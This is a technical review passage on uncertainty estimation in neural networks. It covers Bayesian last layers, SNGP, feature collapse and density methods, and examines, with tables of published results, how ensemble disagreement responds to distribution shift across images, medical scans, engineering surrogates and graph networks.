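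The most direct evidence comes from *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), which compares methods that need relatively little compute with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a way of sampling the posterior that needs a great deal. Deep ensembles approximated Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's predictions reasonably well, and by some measures better than sampling methods conventionally accepted as Bayesian. But their predictions still differed from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's and were more confident. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is also an imperfect reference. According to *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, some of its runs on CIFAR-10 took more than 60 million epochs, and later work questioned whether they had fully explored the posterior.

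When an ensemble is more confident than the Bayesian reference, a given amount of disagreement among its members does not correspond to a fixed risk of error. An engineer therefore has to set the alarm threshold on held-out data, as Nguyen and colleagues do, whether or not the ensemble counts as Bayesian.

### What each method trains, stores and runs

In the table, M is the number of ensemble members, T the number of dropout runs, K the number of stored deviations, S the number of networks drawn from each Gaussian and R the number of independent SWAG runs. An engineer can also draw the SWAG networks once and store them instead of the Gaussian.

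| Method | Training | Copies of the weights stored | Predictions per input | Source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | M full runs | M | M (5 by default) | Separate solutions |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run with dropout | 1 | T (10 can be enough) | Random masks on one solution |
| SWA | One run with a modified final phase | 1 | 1 | None; entropy only |
| SWAG | One run with a modified final phase | K + 2 | S (30 in the original tests) | Gaussian spread around one solution |
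| MultiSWAG | R SWAG runs | R(K + 2) | R × S (S = 20 in the original tests) | Separate solutions and the spread around each |

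## What can a Bayesian last layer detect?

A deep ensemble trains several networks, and Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG run many versions of one network. A Bayesian last layer treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain, so it needs one training run and one pass through the network per input. The rest of the network, the *feature extractor*, turns an input x into a fixed list of numbers φ(x), called its *features*. The final layer multiplies the features by its weights to get a *logit*, the raw score that becomes a probability. The uncertainty therefore depends on the input only through its features, so the layer cannot detect anything that the feature extractor discards.

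### From features to a Gaussian over logits

The last-layer Laplace approximation works on a network that someone has already trained. With two classes there is a single logit a = wᵀφ(x), and the probability of class A is σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The method has three steps:

1. Use the trained weights ŵ as the mean of a Gaussian distribution.
2. Measure how sharply the training loss curves around ŵ, and use the inverse of this curvature as the covariance Σ. If the prior variance of each weight is s², and p_n is the predicted probability for training example n, then

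$$\Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{s^2}I+\sum_{n}p_n(1-p_n)\,\varphi_n\varphi_n^{\top}$$

3. For a new input, the logit then has a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance v:

$$m=\hat w^{\top}\varphi,\qquad v=\varphi^{\top}\Sigma\,\varphi$$

Each training example reduces the variance along the direction of its own features. Suppose the prior variance s² is 1, and 400 training examples all have features (1, 0) and a predicted probability of 0.9. The first weight then has a variance of 1/(1 + 400 × 0.09) = 0.027, and the second still has a variance of 1. A new input with features (1, 0) has a logit variance of 0.027, while one with features (0, 3) has a logit variance of 9.

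The predicted probability is the average of σ(a) over this Gaussian, which has no exact formula. The usual approximation replaces σ with the similar probit curve, the cumulative distribution of a Gaussian, and gives

$$p\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

A logit with a mean of 4 and no variance gives a confidence of σ(4) = 0.98. With a variance of 10, the denominator is √4.93 = 2.22, the corrected logit is 1.80 and the confidence is about 0.86. The correction never changes the sign of the logit, so a two-class model's predictions and accuracy stay the same. To get members to compare, an engineer can draw many sets of last-layer weights and apply them all to the same features, with almost no extra computation.

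### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that if one multiplies almost any input to such a network by a large enough number, its confidence approaches 1. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that, for two classes, a Gaussian over the last layer alone prevents this. If λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the confidence in the limit is at most

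$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\hat w\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right)$$

Multiplying the features by δ multiplies the mean logit by δ and its variance by δ². In the example above, as δ grows, the ordinary confidence σ(4δ) approaches 1, while the corrected confidence approaches σ(4/√(10π/8)), about 0.88.

However, 0.88 is higher than the 0.86 at the starting point, so an operator who waits for confidence to fall would get no warning. The theorem limits how high confidence can go but does not make it lower than on ordinary inputs. When the Gaussian is averaged over numerically, predictive entropy falls from 0.40 to 0.33 nats as the features grow, while mutual information rises from 0.20 to 0.33. The share of sampled last layers that choose the other class stays at about 10%, because the mean and standard deviation of the logit grow in proportion.

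Kristiadi and colleagues tested the Laplace correction on images of random noise with pixel values 100 times too large. Without it, a network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes had an average confidence of 98.9% on this noise, and its confidence separated noise from ordinary images with an AUROC of only 11.3%. With the correction, the confidence fell to 50.6% and the AUROC rose to 99.5%. The test favours the method somewhat, because the researchers had used unscaled noise to choose the prior variance. That choice matters because a larger prior variance lowers confidence on ordinary images too.

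With more classes, the proof no longer applies and the results were less consistent. On noise scaled by 2,000, the last-layer correction gave an AUROC of 100% for a CIFAR-10 network but 9.6% for a ten-class digit classifier, which was still 99.9% confident. A Laplace approximation over all layers, which takes more computation, reached 97.3% for the digit classifier. On ordinary out-of-distribution images, such as house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 network, the last-layer correction raised AUROC by only 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points.

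### Variational last layers

The Laplace approximation leaves the features as ordinary training made them. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, instead train the features and the last-layer Gaussian together. For a classifier, class k has weights with mean w̄_k and covariance S_k. Leaving out a noise term, training minimizes the average over the T examples of

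$$-\bar w_{y}^{\top}\varphi+\ln\sum_{k}\exp\!\left(\bar w_k^{\top}\varphi+\tfrac12\varphi^{\top}S_k\varphi\right)$$

plus 1/T times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the Gaussian from its prior. Without the term containing S_k, the expression is ordinary cross-entropy. With it, uncertainty about a training example costs something. If the correct class has a logit of 3 and the only other class has a logit of 0, the loss is 0.05. If both logits have a variance of 2, the loss rises to 1.05. Training therefore shrinks the variance along the directions that the training features occupy, and the divergence from the prior holds it up elsewhere. The loss needs no random sampling, and for reasonable choices of covariance the extra computation is negligible.

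Harrison and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, then tested how well its confidence distinguished that dataset's images from those in other datasets. The table gives the AUROC in percent. SNGP is the method described next.

| Method | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 94.6 | 89.3 | 79.9 | 79.5 |
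| Last-layer Laplace | 96.5 | 89.8 | 83.4 | 81.1 |
| Variational last layer | 96.9 | 90.0 | 84.9 | 79.1 |
| SNGP | 96.0 | 90.2 | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.4 | 90.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.7 | 91.4 | 81.2 | 81.4 |

All three last-layer methods beat the deep ensemble on house numbers, which look very different from the training images. The ensemble did best when the unfamiliar images were small photographs like the training images. The variational layer can also be added to a finished network with frozen features, but this version scored 94.3% at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, no better than the plain network.

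These comparisons concern confidence, and the layer's samples may differ little from one another. Nguyen and colleagues use a monitor that samples a variational last layer. They report that the samples mostly agree with the average prediction, so they add randomness to increase disagreement.

### SNGP

An ordinary last layer separates classes with flat boundaries in feature space, and its confidence grows with distance from the boundary, even where there are no training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which makes uncertainty depend on distance from the training data. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) justify this dependence with a worst-case argument in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. If nothing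 constrains the true label outside the training domain, the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss gives every class the same probability.

SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose predictions depend on how similar the new input is to the training inputs. Two inputs with feature vectors h and h′ have a similarity of exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. As an input moves away from all the training features, its similarities and mean logits go to zero and its variance rises to a maximum. The prediction becomes uniform, whereas the linear layer in the earlier example settled at 0.88.

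To keep the computation manageable, SNGP passes the features through 1,024 cosine functions with fixed random weights and applies a Laplace approximation to a linear layer on top. During training, *spectral normalization* limits how much each hidden layer can stretch its input after each update, and SNGP accumulates the matrix Σ⁻¹ in the last epoch. At prediction time, it divides the logits by √(1 + πv/8), as in the probit correction.

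Liu and colleagues found that, on two-dimensional toy data, a deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes, and confident about unfamiliar points far from it. Averaging an ensemble's members does not help if they all extrapolate confidently in the same way. SNGP was uncertain everywhere away from the data. Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP among the strongest single-model methods, but note that it misses the uncertainty that comes from having several different solutions, which a deep ensemble samples.

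### Feature collapse

A Bayesian last layer cannot distinguish an unfamiliar input x′ from a familiar input x if the feature extractor gives both the same features. The mean and variance of the logit are then the same for both inputs, as is every sampled prediction, whatever the prior, covariance or kernel in the last layer. This problem is called *feature collapse*. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain that a classifier can do well in training while discarding much of its input, and the discarded part may be the part that has changed.

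Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The task doesn't require features that separate dogs from cats, and the two overlapped heavily in feature space. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. For larger networks trained on ImageNet, the researchers also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real monitor could do. It still failed to separate the harder sets of unfamiliar images, so part of the error comes from the features.

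Training a Gaussian process layer together with the network can make feature collapse worse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) traces this to the training objective, which improves as the determinant of the matrix of similarities between training examples shrinks. The determinant goes to zero as the features line up, so mapping different inputs close together can improve the objective.

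Even without collapse, a variational last-layer classifier can express uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in the learned features, according to *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026). Members of a deep ensemble have separate feature extractors, so an input that collapses in one member may not collapse in another.

### Preserving distances and measuring density

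SNGP's answer to feature collapse is spectral normalization, which is meant to keep distances between inputs roughly intact. Formally, the extractor h should satisfy

$$L_1\,d(x,x')\le\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\le L_2\,d(x,x')$$

for some positive constants L₁ and L₂. The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. A residual network adds a correction g(x) to its input x in each block. If no correction stretches distances by more than a factor α < 1, then B blocks give L₁ = (1 − α)^B and L₂ = (1 + α)^B. To enforce the limit, training estimates each weight matrix's largest singular value and scales the matrix down if the value is above a chosen threshold.

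The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5 and 12 blocks, L₁ is 0.0002 and L₂ is 130, so two quite different inputs may still have nearly equal features. The proof also requires features with as many dimensions as the input, which image classifiers rarely have. Liu and colleagues accept approximate preservation because a strict limit would push the network towards copying its input.

In the SNGP ablations, adding spectral normalization to the Gaussian process layer did not clearly improve detection on images. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the Gaussian process layer alone scored 96.4% and the full SNGP 96.0%. On CIFAR-100 the scores were 83.5% and 84.6%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Spectral normalization helped more in a language task, where a BERT model had to detect requests outside the 150 kinds in its training data. The plain network scored 89.7%, the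 Gaussian process layer 94.1%, SNGP 96.9% and a deep ensemble 96.4%. When Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the regularization on rotated digits, stronger regularization did not reliably improve SNGP's uncertainty estimates.

A *feature-density* method leaves the last layer alone and asks how common an input's features were in training. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, train a residual network with spectral normalization and then fit one Gaussian per class to its features. With π_c for the share of training examples in class c, the density is

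$$q(\varphi)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N(\varphi;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$$

and a low density marks an unfamiliar input. Trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the method had an AUROC of 97.9%, compared with 94.4% for the entropy of a plain network and 97.7% for the predictive entropy of five ensemble members. Against CIFAR-100, the ensemble was slightly ahead, with 92.1% to 91.3%.

Density is much worse at predicting mistakes. Postels and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well each score separated a model's wrong predictions from its right ones. They tested several levels of image corruption and, for simulated driving scenes, changes in daylight and rain.

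| Score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a plain network | 78.2 | 76.2 | 85.4 |
| SNGP | 83.3 | 78.8 | 85.3 |
| Feature density | 67.3 | 63.5 | 46.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.6 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 85.0 | 82.4 | 86.3 |

In the driving scenes, feature density was worse than guessing, and SNGP did no better than the plain network. Postels and colleagues argue that features carry much information besides whether a prediction is correct. This is a serious weakness in a monitor, since rain alone may lower the density even when the predictions are still correct.

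Feature distances also depend on many irrelevant directions. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar data, and the directions that worked for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

### Recent tests on shifted data

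Ovadia (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that several ways of estimating uncertainty fell short under distribution shift, while some that average over models did surprisingly well. Tests of last-layer methods in 2025 and 2026 gave mixed results. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) compared an ordinary last layer, a variational one and its own Bayesian design while fine-tuning a model on ImageNet. It tested how well the model's confidence distinguished ordinary test images from four shifted sets. None of the three did much better than chance on ImageNet-V2, a new collection of photographs of the same classes.

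On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, detection AUROC peaked partway through fine-tuning for all three layers. It then fell by 5.9 points for the ordinary layer, 7.3 for the paper's own design and 2.8 for the variational layer, while accuracy held steady or improved. As the model grew more confident on ImageNet, it also grew more confident on the renditions. A team that uses accuracy alone to decide when to stop training can therefore end up with a weaker warning signal.

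*Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports that SNGP, trained on one set of white blood cell images, gave higher entropy to images from other datasets.

Harrison and colleagues tested their layer on features from a large language model, using film reviews for both training and testing. It was better calibrated than an ordinary network when there were few training examples. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) also tested variational last layers on language models, but included covariate shift and out-of-distribution text. The layers generally did poorly on both, though their high-probability predictions on familiar text were well calibrated.

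*Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) reports the most favourable result. It combines a variational last layer with a fine-tuning method designed to preserve distances between features. After fine-tuning on school science questions, the model stayed well calibrated on several shifted question sets. The paper attributes this to the combination, so the result does not show that a variational layer would do as well on ordinary fine-tuned features.

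Two other studies of language models used Laplace approximations, though not specifically on the last layer. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) found that a Laplace approximation fitted after training was the best calibrated method on familiar questions and small shifts. On large shifts, it was worse calibrated in computer science, law and health than a method that is Bayesian throughout fine-tuning, but better in engineering, with a calibration error of 12.8% against 20.4%. In *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), every method trained on school science was worse calibrated on undergraduate chemistry and physics questions. The Laplace method also had poor accuracy there, so the probit formula's guarantee of unchanged predictions for two classes may not hold for such models.

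## Does disagreement rise on shifted inputs?

In image classifiers, disagreement usually rises on shifted inputs, sometimes severalfold. It rises much less in models that predict physical quantities, and the members of a graph-network ensemble can keep agreeing while their accuracy falls. Even where disagreement rises, error usually rises faster.

### The 2019 benchmark

The early evidence concerned total uncertainty. In 2019, Ovadia et al. measured how the accuracy, calibration and predictive entropy of seven methods changed as the data moved away from the training set. The methods were a plain network, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble of ten members, variational inference over all the weights, last-layer dropout, last-layer variational inference, and temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's logits by a constant fitted on held-out data.

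| Training data | Shifted inputs | Inputs from none of the known classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Rotated or displaced digits | Letters |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 80 corruptions | House numbers |
| ImageNet, photographs | The same 80 corruptions | None |
| Newsgroup messages on 10 topics | Messages on 10 other topics | Sentences from a general text collection |
| 37 million records of online ads | Random replacement of categorical values | None |
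| DNA from 10 classes of bacteria | None | DNA from 60 other classes |

The 80 corruptions are 16 kinds of image damage, such as blur and noise, each at five intensities. Every method's calibration worsened as the shift grew. The next table gives the median and upper quartile of the calibration error, in percent, over the corrupted versions of each dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
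|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Variational, all weights | 6.4 | 18.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Last-layer variational | 13.5 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |

The deep ensemble held up best under heavy corruption, and dropout was usually second. The last-layer methods did no better than the plain network on CIFAR-10. Doubling the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks did not improve them under medium or heavy corruption, so extra size does not explain the ensemble's lead. An ensemble of five gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of 50.

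On text, only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on messages about unfamiliar topics, and the last-layer methods made more confident mistakes than the plain network. On the ad data, the ensemble ranked the records best at most levels of shift, but its median calibration error was 10.0%, compared with 9.7% for the plain network and 8.5% for dropout. Variational inference over all the weights worked best on shifted digits but was hard to train on larger problems. Most methods classified letters as digits with high confidence and low entropy. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, even the best method, the ensemble, was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

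The network may matter as much as the method. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026), ensembles of four wide residual networks trained from scratch reached calibration errors above 16% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Ensembles of four pretrained vision transformers stayed at about 1–2% on corrupted ImageNet images, while a single transformer went from 4% to 10%. The datasets also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

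### From clean images to corrupted and unfamiliar ones

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement as mutual information. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the ordinary test set, the same images corrupted at the strongest of five levels, and images of house numbers. They compared a single network, Monte Carlo dropout with four runs, a four-member deep ensemble and a four-member BatchEnsemble, averaging the results over five random seeds.

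BatchEnsemble is a cheaper imitation of a deep ensemble. Its members share one weight matrix W in each layer, and member i multiplies W, entry by entry, by a matrix made from two short learned vectors:

$$W_i = W\circ r_i s_i^{\top}$$

For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need 1,048,576 weights and BatchEnsemble needs 266,240.

The table gives mutual information and predictive entropy in nats.

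| Method | Mutual information, clean | Corrupted | House numbers | Predictive entropy, clean | Corrupted | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | None | None | None | 0.073 | 0.327 | 0.480 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.449 | 0.608 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 | 0.136 | 0.593 | 0.829 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.088 | 0.400 | 0.495 |

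Disagreement in the deep ensemble was almost five times as high on corrupted images as on clean ones, and more than seven times as high on house numbers. With dropout, disagreement on clean images was lower to begin with, and it was four times as high on corrupted images and five and a half times as high on house numbers. This fits Fort and colleagues' finding that models from separate training runs differ more than models sampled from one run.

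The rise was large, but the loss of accuracy was larger:

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 3.4% | 32.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 2.1% | 25.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.7% | 20.6% |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 3.2% | 30.8% |

The deep ensemble's error rate rose ninefold, from 4.8% to 42.5%, while its mutual information rose fivefold. Its calibration error of 20.6% was the lowest of the four, but an operator who read the ensemble's confidence as its accuracy would still have greatly underestimated its error rate.

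Disagreement also accounted for only part of the added uncertainty. The ensemble's predictive entropy rose by 0.457 nats from clean to corrupted images, with 0.139 from mutual information and 0.318 from average member entropy. The single network's entropy rose 4.5-fold, nearly as steeply as the ensemble's mutual information, so these figures alone do not show that disagreement adds information beyond one model's confidence. The tests also used only the strongest corruption, so they do not show how disagreement responds to milder corruption.

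The ensemble's confidence was better than the single network's at detecting house numbers. With CIFAR-10 images as the positive class, the FPR95 was 19.9% for the ensemble, 31.8% for the single network, 29.7% for BatchEnsemble and 32.4% for dropout. These scores use the confidence of the averaged prediction. Zamyatin and colleagues did not test mutual information as a detector.

BatchEnsemble's mutual information grew four- to fivefold, much as dropout's did, but never exceeded 0.010 nats. An alarm set relative to its own clean baseline might still detect this rise, but the members made almost the same predictions, and accuracy and calibration were close to a single network's. Zamyatin and colleagues also trained small networks on handwritten digits and compared the members in pairs. BatchEnsemble members almost never chose different classes on ordinary digits, corrupted digits or pictures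 of clothing, and their weights had a cosine similarity of about 1. Deep-ensemble members often chose different classes, and their weights were much less similar.

BatchEnsemble's construction limits how much its members can differ. Dividing one member's weight matrix by another's, entry by entry, always gives a rank-1 matrix, whose rows are all multiples of one another. Two separately trained matrices almost never have this property, so a deep ensemble can reach combinations of weights that BatchEnsemble cannot. A more flexible version of BatchEnsemble, which alters each convolution kernel instead of rescaling whole channels, raised mutual information on corrupted images to 0.039 nats but lowered accuracy to 52.1%. Most of the extra entropy came from individual members being less certain.

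BatchEnsemble stored 11.2 million parameters, compared with 44.7 million for the deep ensemble. It still took 61 minutes to train, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for a single network, because every member saw every training image. BatchEnsemble's inventors had reported better results with larger networks and longer training, and Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the difference between those results and their own to scale. They used small networks and did not test transformers or regression.

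### Medical scans

Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, trained three networks to outline brain tumours in MRI scans. They degraded 271 held-out scans with noise, blur, altered contrast and a bias field (a smooth variation in brightness across the image). Disagreement, measured as the variance of the three networks' probabilities, rose by 23% under the strongest bias field and 31% under the strongest blur. A single network's uncertainty rose by about 5% under the bias field, although its calibration error grew by a quarter.

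The shifts reduced the single network's accuracy only slightly. Its Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true outlines, fell from 0.900 to 0.882 under the strongest bias field, and noise and contrast changes barely affected it. Shet and colleagues measured disagreement only in and around the predicted and true tumour. A hospital monitoring new scans would not have the true outline and would have to average over some other region, where disagreement might rise less.

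Sadib, Mukit and colleagues tested a real change of dataset in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026). They trained five networks on one collection of ultrasound images to tell malignant thyroid nodules from benign ones. They set a mutual-information threshold that half of the held-out images from that collection fell below, then applied it unchanged to 614 images from another collection, where only 20.5% fell below it. Accuracy fell from an average of 88.8% in cross-validation on the first collection to 66.8% on the second, and the calibration error rose from 1.4% to 19.0%.

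All five networks started from the same pretrained weights, so disagreement can rise even when members don't start from independent random weights. The cause of the rise is less clear, because the second collection came from another source, the researchers cropped its images by a different procedure, and it had fewer malignant nodules (38.4% against 71.5%). In cross-validation, the ensembles had misclassified benign nodules far more often than malignant ones. If their members also disagreed more on benign nodules, the change in class frequencies alone would have raised average disagreement.

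### Predicting physical quantities

When a model predicts a number, disagreement is the spread of the members' predictions, usually their standard deviation. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) studied networks that replace slow engineering simulations. They trained the networks on fastback cars, whose roofline slopes down to the tail, to predict the air pressure and friction over the car's surface. They then tested the networks on notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and on estate cars.

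The comparison covered a deep ensemble of five models, Monte Carlo dropout with learned dropout rates and 20 runs, and a Gaussian process in place of the output layer. The table gives the change in pressure spread and pressure error relative to fastbacks. The AUROC measures how well a car's average uncertainty separates the new body style from fastbacks. The Gaussian process figures use only the epistemic part of the variance.

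| Method | Body style | Change in spread | Change in error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Notchback | +0.7% | +3.7% | 56.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Notchback | −1.2% | +4.9% | 45.1% |
| Gaussian process | Notchback | −2.3% | +4.5% | 45.2% |
| Deep ensemble | Estate | +10.8% | +34.6% | 88.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Estate | +2.9% | +18.3% | 65.0% |
| Gaussian process | Estate | +3.8% | +23.5% | 68.4% |

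No method reliably distinguished notchbacks from fastbacks, but the errors on notchbacks were only slightly larger. On estates, the ensemble's spread rose by about a third as much as its error. That rise still separated estates from fastbacks fairly well, presumably because averaging over a whole car leaves little variation from one car to the next.

The ensemble's spread was also too small before any shift. Intervals that should have contained 95% of the true values contained 68% on fastbacks, so Tangsali and colleagues multiplied the spread by constants fitted on other fastbacks, between 2.6 and 3.4 depending on the quantity. The rescaled intervals contained 95.4% of the true values on fastbacks and 94.7% on each of the other two styles. For this shift, they remained about right on average, even though the pressure spread lagged behind the pressure error.

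The rescaling failed in a second test, on airflow around wings, which did not include an ensemble. The networks were trained on wings at angles to the airflow between about −2.5 and 12.5 degrees and tested up to 2.5 degrees beyond either end of that range. Average uncertainty separated the new cases from the familiar ones with an AUROC of 77.3% for dropout and 91.4% for the Gaussian process. But the typical error was twice the rescaled standard deviation for dropout and more than four times for the Gaussian process, even with the Gaussian process's learned noise estimate included.

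In simulated car crashes, dropout's spread did not rise with its error. All seven held-out designs lay within the range of the training designs, but two of them produced a strong rebound that the networks predicted badly. Dropout's error on those two was 1.77 times its error on the other five, while its spread was 0.89 times as large. An input can be hard to predict without being unusual, and then nothing makes the samples disagree more.

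### Graph networks

A graph neural network makes predictions about a network of linked items, or nodes, such as the sensors along a road system. In the common message-passing design, each layer updates a node's representation by combining it with those of its neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained five-member ensembles on eight graph datasets and found that the members barely disagreed, a result they call epistemic collapse.

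Part of the evidence is the likelihood gain, or how much more probability the ensemble gives to the correct answers than a single network does. The gain was below 1% on graph classification tasks, compared with roughly 20% on well-known image benchmarks. On regression tasks it was typically about 5%. In a dataset of traffic speeds, the ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at the sensors it had trained on, whereas the uncertainty of a Gaussian process on the same road network grew with distance from those sensors.

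Vieira and colleagues created a distribution shift in two of the datasets by training on nodes whose neighbours have few links to one another and testing on nodes in tightly knit neighbourhoods. On Tolokers2, a classification task, average precision (a measure of how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones) fell from 0.617 to 0.474. On Artnetviews, a regression task, the share of variance that the ensemble explained fell from 0.599 to 0.360. The likelihood gain stayed below 1% on Tolokers2, and on Artnetviews it was below 3%, down from 3.6% without the shift. For comparison, the negative log-likelihoods that Zamyatin and colleagues report for images correspond to a gain of 9% on clean images and 137% on corrupted ones.

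The likelihood gain is only indirect evidence of agreement. If two members give the correct class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, their average of 0.7 is a gain of just 1% over the typical member. Members might therefore still differ noticeably on the shifted nodes, and Vieira and colleagues do not report mutual information for those nodes. On unshifted data, they found that mutual information divided by ln C rarely exceeded 0.1. That is not unusually low, since the same calculation for Zamyatin and colleagues' deep ensemble gives 0.016 on clean images and 0.12 on house numbers. Graphs and images differ most clearly in the likelihood gain, which grew greatly on corrupted photographs but not at all on the shifted graphs.

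Their explanation is that message passing smooths predictions across the graph. The members agree at the training nodes, where they all fit the labels, and if predictions change little between linked nodes, the members cannot drift far apart elsewhere. To make this exact, they use the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared changes in a prediction z across all links:

$$\mathcal E(z)=\sum_{\text{links }(i,j)}(z_i-z_j)^2$$

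Suppose that the members fit the training labels exactly and that the average energy of their predictions is at most ρ. Then the variance between members, added up over all nodes, satisfies

$$V\le\frac{\rho-\mathcal E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

Here E_min is the least energy that any fit to the training labels can have, and λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes. ρ − E_min is the energy left over for disagreement.

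Suppose this spare energy is 0.02. For a single unlabelled node between two training nodes, λ is 2, so the members' predictions have a standard deviation of at most 0.1. For a chain of nine unlabelled nodes between two training nodes, λ is about 0.098, so the total variance can reach 0.204, a typical standard deviation of 0.15 per node. Longer distances from the labels allow more disagreement, but only if there is spare energy. An ensemble of ordinary networks that ignore the links has no such constraint, and in a small demonstration on a chain of 100 nodes, its members disagreed freely between the training nodes.

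The bound explains why disagreement can stay small, but it does not cover training dynamics or predict the effect of a given shift. It applies only to predictions about nodes. It is looser where linked nodes tend to have different labels, because a model that captures those differences must change its predictions from node to node. This fits the result for Chameleon, a dataset of that kind, which had the largest likelihood gain, about 14%. Averaging the members' weights generally gave a model worse than any ordinary member, so the members had reached different weights even though they computed nearly the same function.

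### Which shifts move members apart

How much disagreement rises depends on the type of shift, even for the same model. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) applied nine alterations to remote-sensing images and measured how an ensemble of spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, responded. Medium and large blur raised mutual information and predictive entropy the most. Noise, brightness, darkening and contrast changes had a smaller effect, and a 90-degree rotation or a blanked-out square had almost none. This is probably because a rotated aerial photograph still looks like an aerial photograph, whereas heavy blur removes the textures and edges that classifiers use. Rotation might well produce more disagreement in a model trained on upright street scenes.

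Disagreement among separately trained members should therefore rise clearly when a shift damages or replaces the features that the model relies on, as heavy image corruption and unfamiliar objects do. Dropout gives a smaller rise. Disagreement will probably rise little or not at all when the new inputs closely resemble the training data, as notchbacks resemble fastbacks, or when hard cases lie within the familiar range, as in the crash simulations. Members that share nearly all their weights, or that message passing pushes towards the same smooth function, may barely disagree even under a damaging shift. The evidence is strongest for images. For text and advertising data, the 2019 benchmark recorded only total uncertainty.

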